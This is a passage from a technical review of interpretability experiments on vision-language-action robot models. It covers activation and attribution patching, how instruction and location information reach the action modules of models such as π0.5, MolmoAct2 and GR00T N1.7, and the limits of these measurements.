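Consider a recipient run with the apple on the left, the banana on the right and the instruction "pick up the apple". Undisturbed, the arm reaches left. The researchers describe this choice with three variables. The visual variable $V$ is the layout, which assigns each object a location. The semantic variable $S$ is the requested object. The geometric variable $G$ is the location of that object, so

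$$G = V(S)$$

A patch might transfer any of these from the donor. To tell them apart, the researchers make three comparisons with different donors.

| Comparison | Donor run | Donor reaches | Patch carries layout | Patch carries requested object | Patch carries target location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: instruction and layout differ | Banana left, apple right, "pick up the banana" | Left | Right | Right | Left |
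| B: only the instruction differs | Apple left, banana right, "pick up the banana" | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| C: only the layout differs | Banana left, apple right, "pick up the apple" | Right | Right | Left | Right |

The last three columns show which way the recipient should reach after the patch. "Left" means no change, or $E = 0$, and "right" means a full switch, or $E = 1$.

In comparison A, if the patch transfers the layout, the recipient's instruction still names the apple, but the copied activations place the apple on the right. The arm therefore goes right, where the banana actually lies. If the patch transfers the requested object, the arm also goes right, because the target becomes the banana, which is on the right in the recipient's own scene. The arm still reaches left only if the patch transfers the target location, because the donor was also reaching left.

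In Comparison B, the scene is the same in both runs, so copying activations that encode the layout changes nothing. Copying activations that encode "banana" has the same effect as copying those that encode "right". Comparison C instead uses the same instruction in both runs, so copying activations that encode the request changes nothing, but copying those that encode either the layout or the location sends the arm right.

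No single comparison can identify which variable a site carries, but each variable should produce a different pattern of shifts across A, B and C. The shifts should be 1, 0 and 1 for a site that carries the layout, 1, 1 and 0 for the requested object, and 0, 1 and 1 for the location. The researchers therefore patch the same layers and tokens in every comparison.

A site that carries both the layout and the requested object also gives 0, 1 and 1, because patching it transfers the donor's layout and request, which together determine the donor's location. This overlap matters for the connections to the action expert.

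### The sweep over the connections

The researchers patch each connection individually and each run of three adjacent connections, at all token positions, while the backbone's own computation stays unchanged. The main results are averages over comparisons B and C, in which the target location changes.

These sweeps took 144,768 patches, or 832 (416 for each of the two comparisons) at each of 90 single connections and 84 windows. Every window therefore contains three connections, even at the ends of the network.

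In every model, a few connections have a much larger effect than the rest. The table compares their share of the total effect with the share they would have if the effect were the same at every layer.

| Model | Best single connection | Even share of one | Best three adjacent connections | Even share of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MolmoBot | Over 50% | 2.8% | Close to 70% | 8.3% |
| π0.5 | Over 35% | 5.6% | Over 70% | 16.7% |
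| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 30% | 2.8% | Just over 40% | 8.3% |

MolmoBot's peak is at layer 24, and its best window is centred there. The paper numbers layers from 0, so this is the 25th of 36, about two thirds of the way through the backbone. For π0.5, the researchers identify layers 14 to 16, which are the 15th to 17th of 18, almost at the end. They call such a band the action-conditioning interface, meaning the one to three connections through which the action expert receives most of the causally relevant information.

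In MolmoBot, patching two neighbouring connections along with layer 24 adds less than 20 percentage points to the effect of patching layer 24 alone. In π0.5, patching a window of three connections has roughly twice the effect of patching the best single connection. Patching only one of π0.5's 18 connections leaves the other 17 supplying "left", so the expert has to combine conflicting inputs. Patching three at once removes some of the conflict. A single-connection patch can therefore understate a layer's role in ordinary operation, when all the connections agree.

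### What the expert reads from the interface

Comparison A produces almost no shift. The average $E$ stays within 0.022 of zero at every connection and every three-layer window in all three models, including where B and C produce their largest effects.

Suppose MolmoBot's layer 24 supplied the expert with the requested object's name and other connections supplied the layout. Patching layer 24 in comparison A would then replace "apple" with "banana" but keep the recipient's layout, where the banana is on the right. The path should therefore move right by about as much as it does in comparison B. It should also move right if layer 24 supplied the layout instead. Neither shift occurs. A simple explanation is that layer 24 supplies the requested object's location, so the patch replaces "left" with "left".

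The overlap described above is still a problem. Layer 24 could supply both the layout and the request, and the expert could combine them itself. Because a connection patch replaces every token position at once, it would then transfer both from the donor, and comparison A would still give zero.

To test this, the researchers patched separate groups of tokens in the backbone at the interface layers. If the image tokens held the layout and the text held the request, patching only one group would combine one scene's layout with the other's request, and the arm would move right in comparison A. Patching the image tokens, the noun or all the text changed $E$ by at most 0.05 in comparison A. At the same layers, the shifts in B and C were between 0.42 and 0.88.

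This result rules out the possibility that image tokens carry the layout while text tokens carry the request. The paper concludes that it rules out the alternative, but it is weaker evidence against the same text tokens carrying both, because patching all the text tokens would replace both together. To tell whether the text tokens carry both or an already computed location, comparison A would need patches to smaller groups of text tokens or to parts of their vectors.

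$E$ also measures only movement along the line from one object to the other. In comparison A, the donor is reaching for a banana on the left and the recipient for an apple on the left. If the patch changed how wide the gripper opened or the angle of its approach, $E$ could still be zero. The evidence is good that the interface determines which side the arm goes to, but it doesn't rule out that the expert gets other information about the object there. The researchers similarly caution that the location might be represented as a coordinate or as part of a motor plan specific to that place.

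### How narrow the interface is

If a narrow bottleneck must account for most of the measured effect, MolmoBot has one at a single connection and π0.5 has one across three adjacent connections. MolmoAct2 has none, because its best window produces just over 40% of the shift. This contradicts the paper's claim that one to three adjacent layers account for most of the conditioning in each model.

The effect in MolmoAct2 is still far from evenly spread. Three of its 36 connections have almost five times the effect they would have if every connection mattered equally. The three connections in π0.5's window make up a sixth of its connections and have about four times their even share. By this ratio, MolmoAct2 is slightly more concentrated, although π0.5's window carries a larger share of the total effect.

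These percentages are only approximately shares of a total. In comparison B, patching every connection gives the expert exactly the inputs that produce the reference path, so $E$ must equal 1. In comparison C, the donor reaches for an apple on the right, while the reference path leads to a banana on the right, so patching every connection might give an $E$ slightly above or below 1. The effects of individual connections also need not sum to the effect of patching them together.

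To address the second problem, the researchers run a leave-out test, patching every connection except one or except a window of three adjacent ones. If the effects were additive, excluding the best window would leave a shift of about 0.3 in MolmoBot, slightly less in π0.5, and almost 0.6 in MolmoAct2. The shift would fall to almost zero if the excluded connections were indispensable, and would stay near 1 if others could fully replace them.

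Excluding the strongest connections "substantially reduces behavioral transfer, but appreciable effects remain", and the researchers accept that the other connections have some joint influence. The interface therefore has the most influence, but it is not the only route. If an engineer changes the target only at MolmoBot's layer 24, the other 35 connections still supply the old target, and the arm will probably be pulled toward both.

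The researchers also checked whether the peaks depend on the choice of $E$ by measuring the root-mean-square distance, in millimetres, between the patched and undisturbed paths. This distance includes movement in every direction. The peaks stayed in the same places in all three models, so sideways movement that $E$ cannot measure is unlikely to hide another strong band, at least in comparisons B and C.

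The simplicity of the task is a larger limitation. Every scene has two objects in two locations, so the measure can register a full effect from the choice between left and right alone. The experiment therefore shows a concentrated band only for choosing between two places on a table. A robot reaching into a cluttered drawer also needs height, depth and grasp angle, which the expert may read from other layers.

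The restriction to the first timestep matters for the same reason. At the start of an episode, the arm is far from both objects and only has to move in the right direction. The researchers acknowledge that closing the fingers, lifting the object and letting go may depend on different layers. They point out that policies trained to read only the interface layers still complete whole tasks. This suggests that those layers are sufficient after retraining, but it doesn't show what the original model reads while grasping.

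### How the backbone combines the image and the instruction

The researchers trace where the location comes from by patching the residual stream inside the backbone at one layer and one group of tokens. Unlike a connection patch, this also changes what the later layers compute. A patch at an early layer can therefore move the path the full distance even if the expert reads nothing important directly from that layer.

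Image tokens in early layers carry the scene's layout. When the scenes differ, as in comparisons A and C, replacing the image tokens from the more influential camera in these layers moves the path almost the full distance, and the effect declines with depth. The more influential camera is the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot and the outside camera in MolmoAct2. An experimenter who patched only the wrist view in all three models could wrongly conclude that MolmoAct2 makes little use of the image.

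The noun in the instruction carries the identity of the requested object. In comparison A, researchers can copy the noun token from a run with the banana on the left into a run with the apple on the left and the banana on the right. The arm then moves right, toward the banana in its own scene. It would still have moved left if the token carried the target's location from the first run. Patching the noun in early layers also redirects the arm in comparison B, where only the instruction differs, but in MolmoAct2 it has little effect in comparison C, where both runs use the same noun. This pattern is expected if the noun carries the object's identity, and it weakens in deeper layers.

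In middle and later layers, the text tokens carry information about the target's location. Comparison C gives the clearest evidence because the donor and recipient have identical instructions, so any effect of patching the text tokens must come from scene information that attention has moved there. Patching these tokens redirects the arm in B and C but has little effect in A, as expected if they encode the target's location.

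Patches near the top of the backbone have almost no effect. In MolmoAct2, no patch to any of the tested token groups shifts the path by more than 0.001 from layer 27 onward, which covers about the top nine layers. In MolmoBot, the shifts are below 0.005 from layer 29 onward. The expert has connections to these layers, but they have practically no influence on which side the arm goes to. The part of MolmoAct2's shift that its best three connections don't account for therefore most likely comes from other connections below layer 27.

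MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 give similar maps, although their experts read the backbone differently. MolmoBot also learned entirely from 1.7 million simulated robot demonstrations, whereas MolmoAct2 learned from real ones. MolmoBot was therefore tested on the DROID scenes without having trained on any real robot images. This probably does not undermine the comparison, since *MolmoB0T* reports that the robot succeeded in 79.2% of its pick-and-place trials in real rooms.

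The researchers suggest that the backbone's architecture, especially its attention mask, determines where task information ends up. The similarity between the two Molmo-based models fits this explanation, but their backbones come from the same family and share much of their earlier training, which could also explain the similarity. Training two copies of one backbone with different masks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

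### The text tokens that carry the location

In MolmoAct2, the location is spread across more than one word. The researchers used a greedy search on comparison C to look for the smallest group of text tokens that reproduced at least 75% of the effect of patching all 79 text tokens, leaving out the tokens for the robot's state. The search starts with the most effective token and repeatedly adds the one that increases the effect most.

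Swapping the activations of just four tokens at layer 18 keeps 89% of the effect. These tokens are the noun that names the target, the full stop at the end of the task sentence, the word "The" right after it, and "the" in a later phrase about the robot's current state. The last three don't refer to the apple, but they come after both the images and the noun, so MolmoAct2's mask lets them take in information from both.

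Removing any one of the four tokens brings the group below 75%, a loss of more than 14 percentage points. This includes the noun, even though patching it alone has little effect in comparison C. The noun seems to contribute mainly when the other three tokens are consistent with it, so a sweep that patches one token at a time would miss its contribution.

The groups change quickly with depth:

| MolmoAct2 layer | Tokens in the smallest group found | Share of the all-text effect kept |
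|---|---:|---:|
| 18 | 4 | 89% |
| 19–21 | 10–11 | 76–77% |
| 22 | 5 | 77% |

From layer 19, the groups include words from the question that asks the model for an action, and the readout token, a marker at the end of the prompt that cues the model to output an action. At layer 22, the readout token and four tokens at sentence boundaries are enough, without any words from the question. Patching the readout token alone has its largest effect around layers 22 and 23.

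The researchers suspect that MolmoAct2 computes the target's location in this region, but copying the location between tokens would produce a similar pattern. Before copying starts, patching a few source tokens is enough because the change carries through to everything downstream. During copying, some tokens have received the location and others have not, so an effective patch has to cover both. Once most of the location information has reached the readout token, patching fewer positions is enough again.

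The greedy search can miss a smaller group whose tokens are useful only together. The groups at layers 19 to 22 are only one or two percentage points above the 75% threshold, so it is unsurprising that removing any token takes them below it. The researchers repeated the measurement with three noise samples that they had not used in the search, and the groups kept 72% to 90% of the effect. This shows that the groups are stable under new noise, but it provides little evidence about new objects because the researchers did not hold back any object pairs.

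### Image tokens that carry the instruction

Comparison B uses identical images in both runs. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so patching them has no effect. In π0.5, patching the image tokens in intermediate layers redirects the arm toward the other object. Because the images are identical, the difference in those tokens' activations must come from the instruction.

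This follows from a design choice made before the backbone was used in a robot model. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports allowing attention in both directions over the images and the prompt so that image tokens could take part in processing the question from the start. In its tests, one-way masks on the prompt alone, or on the prompt and images together, performed clearly worse. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes the same two-way mask for the robot model, where it also covers the robot's state. Information flows only from the backbone to the action expert, so the expert cannot be the source of the information in the image tokens.

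In comparison A, patching π0.5's image tokens has less effect in deeper layers, but in B and C it still redirects the arm. Patching these tokens transfers the layout in early layers, but by the intermediate layers it transfers something closer to the location of the requested object.

This may help explain why π0.5's success rate hardly fell when Shi and colleagues blocked its action tokens from attending to the instruction's words. If the image tokens already encode the target when the expert attends to them, the expert does not need the words. The model might also infer the task from familiar LIBERO scenes without any instruction, so the patching result makes the first explanation more plausible but does not prove it.

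The layers that determine which object the robot reaches for therefore depend on the information and tokens being swapped, even within one model and one scene. A claim that a behaviour depends on early or late layers is incomplete unless it names both. In MolmoAct2, replacing the noun's activations in the early layers redirects the arm to the banana, because later layers have yet to retrieve the banana's position. The same replacement near the top has no effect. Replacing the text-token activations in comparison C at layer 18 changes where the arm goes, although the instruction still names the same object. In π0.5, changing only the text-token activations in the middle of the backbone may not be enough to redirect the arm, because the image tokens can already carry the old target.

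### The same three variables in a model without a robot

A vision-language model that only answers questions goes through similar stages. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 language-model layers. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model has to find the panel with the star and then read its letter.

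Their source and target runs differ in both the image and the question, and they chose the letters so that each kind of transferred information leads to a different answer. Suppose the source question asks for the heart, in panel 4 of the source image, and the target question asks for the star, in panel 1 of the target image. If a patch transfers the resolved location, the target run's answer is the letter in panel 4 of the target image. If it transfers only the request, the answer is the letter inside the heart in the target image. If it transfers the layout, the answer is the letter in whichever panel held the star in the source image. If it copies the source answer, the output is the letter from panel 4 of the source image.

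Using several panels means that one pair of runs can separate cases that would take three comparisons with only two locations, and that the result doesn't depend on a choice between left and right.

Gandikota and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream from the source to the target at the colon just before the answer, and the effect depended on the layer. Up to layer 20, the target's answer stayed the same in at least 99.6% of cases. Between layers 23 and 29, the model answered with the letter at the source's location in the target's image. From layer 30, it gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases.

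The location appears earlier at another token, the shape word "star", where patches transfer it weakly in layers 16 to 20. The researchers traced this to 16 of the model's 1,152 attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. Replacing the outputs of these heads, which are in layers 15 to 21, at the shape word switched the answer to the source's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for the same number of random heads from the same layers. The dependence therefore spans seven layers but involves only a small part of each, so it would look fairly broad in a sweep over whole layers and very sparse in a sweep over heads.

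Patching heads also separates the request from the layout at the point where the two combine. A head's queries set the search criteria, and the keys at the image tokens determine what can match them. Replacing the queries of eight heads transferred the request in 81.0% of cases. Replacing the image keys that eight heads read transferred the layout in 83.1%. Replacing both together gave the source's location in 95.0%. This last result illustrates the ambiguity in comparison A, because swapping the request and the layout at once looks the same as swapping the location they produce. The separate query and key patches resolve this ambiguity in the language model. The same patches on a robot model would test whether text tokens at the interface hold the computed location or still hold the request and the layout.

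Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then carry the location from the shape word to the colon. Besides testing transfer, Gandikota and colleagues tested whether these heads are necessary by blocking them from reading the text. The model then kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

They also chose the heads on one set of image pairs, decided how many to include on another, and reported the results on 500 new pairs. The equivalent steps for MolmoAct2's token groups all used the same 13 object pairs.

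The order of events is similar in MolmoAct2, where location spreads over the text tokens around layer 18 and reaches the readout token around layers 22 and 23. Both networks have 36 layers, but the agreement in layer numbers may be a coincidence. The robot evidence is also weaker on one point, because the backbone patches in MolmoAct2 show positions from which the location can be transferred, and the researchers say it may also be present elsewhere. Blocking attention to the four tokens at layer 18, and changing nothing else, would show whether MolmoAct2 needs them.

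## Changing the instruction and patching the action module

The matched-scene experiments located the backbone layers that pass the reach location to the action expert, but they didn't test the expert's own layers. Wulff and Cangelosi patch inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which have 18 and 32 layers respectively. They keep the scene the same and change only the instruction. Both models had extra training on LIBERO-10, and the experiment uses 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of the same suite.

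### Five changes to an instruction

Each corrupted run has the same camera images and robot state as its clean run. The instruction differs in one of five ways, which the researchers ordered from mild to severe:

| Change | What the researchers replace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A noun or verb | "mug" becomes "cup" |
| More general term | A noun or verb | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
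| Opposite direction | A direction word | "the left plate" becomes "the right plate" |
| Absent object | A noun, using a list of 50 objects found in no LIBERO scene | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| Empty instruction | The whole text | No words remain |

The synonym and general-term changes alter nouns and verbs separately, so the model's sensitivity to the object can be compared with its sensitivity to the action. The direction change leaves the "up" in "pick up" alone and skips any instruction without a separate direction word. Its results therefore come from fewer tasks than the other changes' results, and some of the difference between changing a direction and changing a noun may come from the different sets of tasks.

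The ordering by severity is only approximate. A language model proposed the replacement words, and the researchers checked them against two lexical databases, but "stove" can still become "kiln" or "boiler". The general term for a stove, a microwave and a moka pot is "kitchen appliance", so a request to put the moka pot on the stove would become a request to put one kitchen appliance on another. This loses more information than replacing "mug" with "drinking vessel".

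### The patching site and the measure

In each layer, Wulff and Cangelosi patch the activations before the MLP, immediately after the attention block's output projection, the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads. They chose this site because language enters both action modules through attention.

They call this patching the residual stream, but they also say it isolates what one layer's attention contributes. If so, replacing the whole stream at a given layer could have a large effect even where this patch has a small one.

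The flow-matching loss used as the measure covers only one velocity prediction. GR00T N1.7 makes four by default to produce one action chunk, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*. A layer's effect on the loss therefore doesn't show whether the remaining predictions would undo the change.

The target velocity always comes from the original demonstration, even when the instruction asks for something else. Suppose the demonstration puts a mug on the left plate and the corrupted instruction names the right plate. The loss rises whether the model correctly moves right or moves nowhere useful. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that language influences the action, and leave open whether the model interprets it correctly. The matched-scene experiments could distinguish these cases because they had a reference path to the other object.

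### A periodic pattern in GR00T N1.7

In GR00T N1.7, the effects are concentrated in layers 0 to 10 and fade past the middle of the module. Reversing a direction has the largest effect, especially at layers 3, 5 and 7. The other changes have almost identical effects in layers 1 to 7 and differ mainly between layers 9 and 17. In the late layers, the empty instruction has the largest effect.

Eleven layers are about a third of the module, so this early region is too broad to be called a bottleneck. The researchers patched one layer at a time and ran no leave-out test, so the profile can't show whether each early layer is necessary or they can replace one another.

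Within this region, the effect rises at the odd-numbered layers, which use self-attention. The even-numbered layers use cross-attention, and the mask lets the action tokens attend to the instruction only at every fourth layer, starting at layer 0. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that language enters at a cross-attention layer and the next self-attention layer amplifies it. This would explain the peak at layer 5, just after the instruction enters at layer 4.

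The fit is imperfect because the instruction enters every four layers but the effect rises every two. Layer 3 follows layer 2, where the mask hides the instruction, yet it is among the three layers most affected by a reversed direction. Layer 3 may still be processing what entered at layer 0, or the image embeddings may also carry the instruction. Jetson AI Lab lists a separate four-layer self-attention network for GR00T N1.7's vision-language features. If image positions can attend to text positions in that network, reading the image would also bring in language.

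The researchers call the link to the architecture a hypothesis because π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 differ in much more than how language enters. The interval in the mask is a setting, so developers could test the hypothesis directly by training a copy of GR00T N1.7 that can read the instruction at every sixth layer. If the hypothesis is right, the peaks should move.

The similarity measure CKA does show a spike every four layers, but it ranks the changes differently. An empty instruction alters GR00T N1.7's activations most and a synonym least, as the researchers expected. A reversed direction barely alters them, although it has the largest estimated effect on the loss in the early layers. The researchers suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. An engineer who looked for important layers by measuring changes in activations would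 have missed the effect of reversing a direction.

### Why π0.5's profile is less certain

In π0.5, the estimated effects are strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and past layer 12. At layer 1, the direction of the effect is notably reversed. Changing a verb has a slightly larger effect than changing a noun, the opposite of the result for GR00T N1.7.

These profiles are estimates from attribution patching. Wulff and Cangelosi compared them with exact activation patching on selected layers:

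| Model | Correlation between estimated and exact effects | Correlation between their rankings |
|---|---:|---:|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

In GR00T N1.7, the estimate is a good substitute for exact patching. In π0.5, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so a layer's estimated effect is almost useless for predicting its exact effect.

The worst errors occur for reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. The estimates there lie between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gives effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates have the wrong sign and are at least 38 times too small. With reversed directions excluded, the correlation between the rankings rises to 0.251 but is still not statistically significant, and the correlation between the effects is only 0.097.

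The researchers attribute the errors to non-linear interactions, which accumulate when many layers lie between the patched layer and the output. Depth alone can't explain why the estimate fails in π0.5, because GR00T N1.7's action module is almost twice as deep. How the two modules combine their inputs may matter more, though the experiment doesn't test this. In π0.5, action tokens and backbone tokens share one softmax, so changing one input also changes the weight of the others.

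The bands around layer 6 and past layer 12 are therefore only candidates. Exact patching supports the importance of some early layers, since the estimate is often too low at layers 0, 1 and 5, but it covered only selected layers and so doesn't give a complete profile. Exact patching of all 18 layers under all five changes would be feasible, since it would take 45,000 runs for 500 time steps, compared with the more than 775,000 patches in the matched-scene experiments.

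### Negative effects in the late layers

In both models, some of the last layers have negative estimated effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest self-repair as a possible cause. In language models, later components sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call the Hydra effect. If a changed instruction disturbed layer 3, for example, layers 14 to 17 might adjust their outputs and bring the robot's movement back toward its usual path. This correction could overshoot, leaving the corrupted run closer to the demonstration than the clean run was.

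This explanation is hard to assess because of how the paper handles signs. Under its formula, any patch that restores the demonstrated movement has a negative effect, so the negative values in the late layers are expected and the positive values elsewhere need explaining. The self-repair argument instead relies on a negative value meaning that the corruption helped. Exact patching of π0.5 under reversed directions gives negative effects, as expected under the formula for a useful patch. The sizes of the effects are easier to interpret than their signs.

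An experimenter could test for self-repair by disturbing an early layer while holding the later layers' outputs at their values from the clean run. If the later layers normally compensate for the disturbance, the final error should be larger when they are held fixed. Self-repair would also be a form of redundancy, so patching layers one at a time would understate how much the early layers contribute.

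### Sensitivity to words and obedience to them

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on whole tasks with changed instructions. On LIBERO-10, replacing the object names with random nouns left π0.5's success rate almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 92.4% for the original wording. GR00T N1.7's fell from 94.4% to 87.4%. When an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 59.6%.

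These results agree with Wulff and Cangelosi's findings that absent objects have little effect on π0.5 and that GR00T N1.7 is more sensitive to language overall. They also show that the models can often complete LIBERO-10 tasks without a useful instruction, because the scene often indicates the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share the same scene, an unrelated sentence reduced success to 11.7% for π0.5 and 4.0% for GR00T N1.7. A layer profile from LIBERO-10 therefore describes how the models process language when they often don't need it. The same measurement on LIBERO-Goal might show larger effects or effects in other layers.

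A model can also be sensitive to an instruction without following it. In LIBERO-Object, Jiang and colleagues replaced the target's name with that of another visible, reachable object. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0% of attempts and the original in 86.5%, while GR00T N1.7 went for the new object in only 1.3% and the original in 96.5%. GR00T N1.7 reacts more strongly than π0.5 inside its action module but follows the new instruction less often. This comparison is loose because the experiments use different suites and the loss depends on how each model scales its actions, but it is still evidence against using the size of a language effect to measure understanding.

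π0.5 looks better in the matched-scene experiments, where changing "apple" to "banana" gave a different path. Wulff and Cangelosi, and Jiang and colleagues, tested versions of π0.5 with extra training on LIBERO, where the same scene repeatedly appears with the same target. This training could teach a model to rely on the scene, so a language map of a LIBERO-trained π0.5 may not hold for other versions.

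### One decisive block in VLA-Adapter

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is a different kind of test because the correct movement stays the same. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) studies this in VLA-Adapter, a small VLA whose Qwen language-model backbone feeds a separate 24-block action policy. The model succeeds in 98.2% of LIBERO-Goal attempts with the original instructions but in only 46.8% with reworded ones, such as "switch the stove on" instead of "turn on the stove".

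The model retains some of the meaning of a reworded instruction. Yin and Zhang compared the actions predicted for each reworded instruction with those predicted for the original instructions of all ten tasks in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task in 67.5% of cases, versus 10% by chance.

They then ran the original and reworded instructions under identical conditions. In the reworded run, they replaced only the Qwen feature entering the final action block with its counterpart from the original run. The visual input, the robot state and the other 23 blocks stayed as they were. They measured how much of the difference in the predicted actions disappeared:

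$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{d(\text{patched},\ \text{original})}{d(\text{reworded},\ \text{original})}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two sets of predicted actions. Recovery is 0 if the patch brings the actions no closer to the original ones and 1 if it makes them identical. Unlike the trajectory shift $E$, recovery penalises sideways movement. If a patch closes 4 centimetres of a 10-centimetre gap but also moves the actions 3 centimetres sideways, the remaining distance is 6.7 centimetres, so recovery is 0.33, while $E$ is 0.4.

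Replacing this one feature removed 96.8% of the difference and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. When the researchers inserted a feature from a different task instead, the predicted actions moved toward that task. This control shows that the block responds to the feature's content and that the patch doesn't simply push the model back to a default movement.

The success rate shows that the patch also works over a whole task. An experimenter can keep a language feature matched to the changing scene by recomputing it from the current images with the original wording.

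To find which part of the feature causes the trouble, Yin and Zhang used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions along which rewording shifts Qwen's output, then removed those directions from the features for the two remaining tasks. The gap between the predicted actions fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Success on whole tasks rose from 55% to 90%, but this evidence is limited because there were only 20 attempts. Rewording therefore seems to add a consistent shift that the action policy responds to as if it were a meaningful change.

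The final block is a bottleneck for the difference between two wordings, but the policy still needs the other blocks. When the researchers gave VLA-Adapter a new language encoder and trained only the final block to use it, the model succeeded in 34% of reworded tasks. Training the last four blocks gave 49%, and training the whole policy gave 75%. Replacing one feature works when the rest of the policy has already learned to use features of that type, but learning to use a new type involves many more blocks.

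### The same test in SmolVLA, π0.5 and ParaVLA

No other model in the comparison has a block with so much influence. The best single layer recovers 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Yin and Zhang conclude that these models process the task across many layers.

For π0.5, this conclusion seems to contradict the narrow interface found in the matched-scene experiments. The measurements disagree less than the conclusions do, because the best single connection in those experiments produced just over 35% of the shift. Yin and Zhang patched one layer at a time, so their sweep couldn't reveal a band of three layers that work together.

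The patches in the reworded-instruction experiments also replaced less at each layer. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, they replaced the keys and values of only the instruction's tokens, whereas a connection patch in the matched-scene experiments replaced those of every token. π0.5's image tokens can attend to the instruction, so they would still carry information from the reworded version after the patch. The low recovery shows that correcting the text at one layer isn't enough, but it doesn't show how widely the dependence is spread. A windowed sweep over all tokens on the same reworded tasks would be a fairer test of that.

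Yin and Zhang attribute the differences to architecture. They point out that SmolVLA's text network stays frozen during training but still has no single point where a patch corrects the action, so changes to the language weights can't be spreading the dependence. In VLA-Adapter, the decisive block sits directly before the output, so no later block can counteract the patch. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, training data and how they generate actions.

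The fourth model is ParaVLA, which the same researchers designed to handle rewording. It encodes the instruction and the images separately and combines them only in an action expert with eight blocks. They patch the keys and values that this expert reads from the text. ParaVLA succeeds in 92% of tasks with the original wording and 91% with new wording. Its predicted actions hardly change with the wording, so a patch has little difference to recover, and recovery is a less useful measure for this model.

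Before making a claim about all four designs, Yin and Zhang set three conditions for what they call a universal semantic breakpoint:

1. Retention, which measures how much closer a reworded instruction stays to its own task than to a wrong one, falls by at least 0.10, and the confidence interval for the fall excludes zero.
2. A patch recovers at least half of the difference in the predicted actions.
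3. Inserting a feature from the wrong task significantly moves the actions toward that task.

None of the models met all three criteria. VLA-Adapter's final block easily passes the recovery threshold and responds to wrong-task features, so it probably failed on retention. This fits the finding that the instruction's meaning is preserved up to the action policy, which then processes it poorly.

The researchers still call the final block a strict bottleneck, but only for VLA-Adapter, based on the 96.8% recovery and the wrong-task control. They explicitly do not claim that every architecture has an equivalent. An engineer could reasonably edit that block in VLA-Adapter, but these results give no reason to choose the last layer of π0.5.

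### Reading actions from intermediate layers

Jiang and colleagues trace the instruction's influence through the action module without patching. Their method, the action lens, adapts the technique of applying a language model's final output matrix to its middle layers. It works in the action module but not in the backbone, because the module has its own output operations for turning vectors into a velocity.

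At denoising step $s$ and layer $\ell$, they take the action tokens' hidden state $h^{(s,\ell)}$ and pass it through the model's own output operations $R_s$, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives a provisional velocity. They then take one step from the current noisy actions $x^{(s)}$:

$$\hat a^{(s,\ell)} = x^{(s)} + \Delta_s\, R_s\!\left(h^{(s,\ell)}\right)$$

$\Delta_s$ is the model's usual step size. They repeat this from the same noise with a changed instruction, then compute the mean squared difference between the two provisional actions at each layer and step. They test π0.5, GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

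For each model, they recorded one successful attempt at a LIBERO-Object task and saved the inputs each time the model planned a new chunk. They then generated actions from those inputs with different instructions but never executed the actions, so the robot's path couldn't affect the comparison.

In all four models, naming an object that isn't in the scene generally changed the provisional actions least, naming another visible object changed them more, and an unrelated sentence changed them most. The differences generally grew toward the later denoising steps. Their distribution across layers varied between models, and Jiang and colleagues don't identify a common depth at which the instruction takes effect. The readout therefore doesn't independently confirm the early layers in GR00T N1.7 or the candidate bands in π0.5.

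Some of the growth over the denoising steps occurs because differences between the two runs accumulate. Both runs begin with the same noise, but after the first step each continues from its own partly formed actions. Suppose a changed instruction shifts one velocity value by 0.5 at every step, and the model takes ten steps of 0.1. The two actions differ by 0.05 after one step and by 0.5 after ten, so the squared difference grows a hundredfold even though the model's sensitivity to the instruction stays the same. At later steps, even the first layer receives different actions in the two runs, so the first step gives the cleanest comparison between layers.

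The experiment changes only the instruction, so it shows that the instruction affects the hidden states. It can't show that later layers use the resulting changes. The output operations were trained on the last layer's vectors, and they may decode an earlier layer incorrectly if it stores the same information in a different form. A large difference at layer 5 could therefore come from the readout itself, or later layers could cancel it before the model acts. Even when the difference is small, the hidden states may contain information that a later layer turns into a very different movement.

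The size of the difference also doesn't indicate its direction. In LIBERO-Object, naming another visible object altered the provisional actions, but the robots still mostly reached for the original target. To test whether a layer's response to the new name affects the final path, an experimenter would have to copy that layer's activations into a run with the original instruction and check whether the path turns toward the newly named object.

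## Replaying and steering activations during whole tasks

A patch that turns one predicted movement toward the banana may not make the robot pick up the banana, because the robot soon observes the scene again and can turn back toward the apple. Even if experimenters patch every prediction, the model may correct each shift as it appears, so they have to run the whole task to see the effect.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example from OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of action tokens. Steering its activations toward or away from one mug changed the arm's path and pace, but the arm still went to the white mug first, as it would have without steering.

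### Replaying one task inside another

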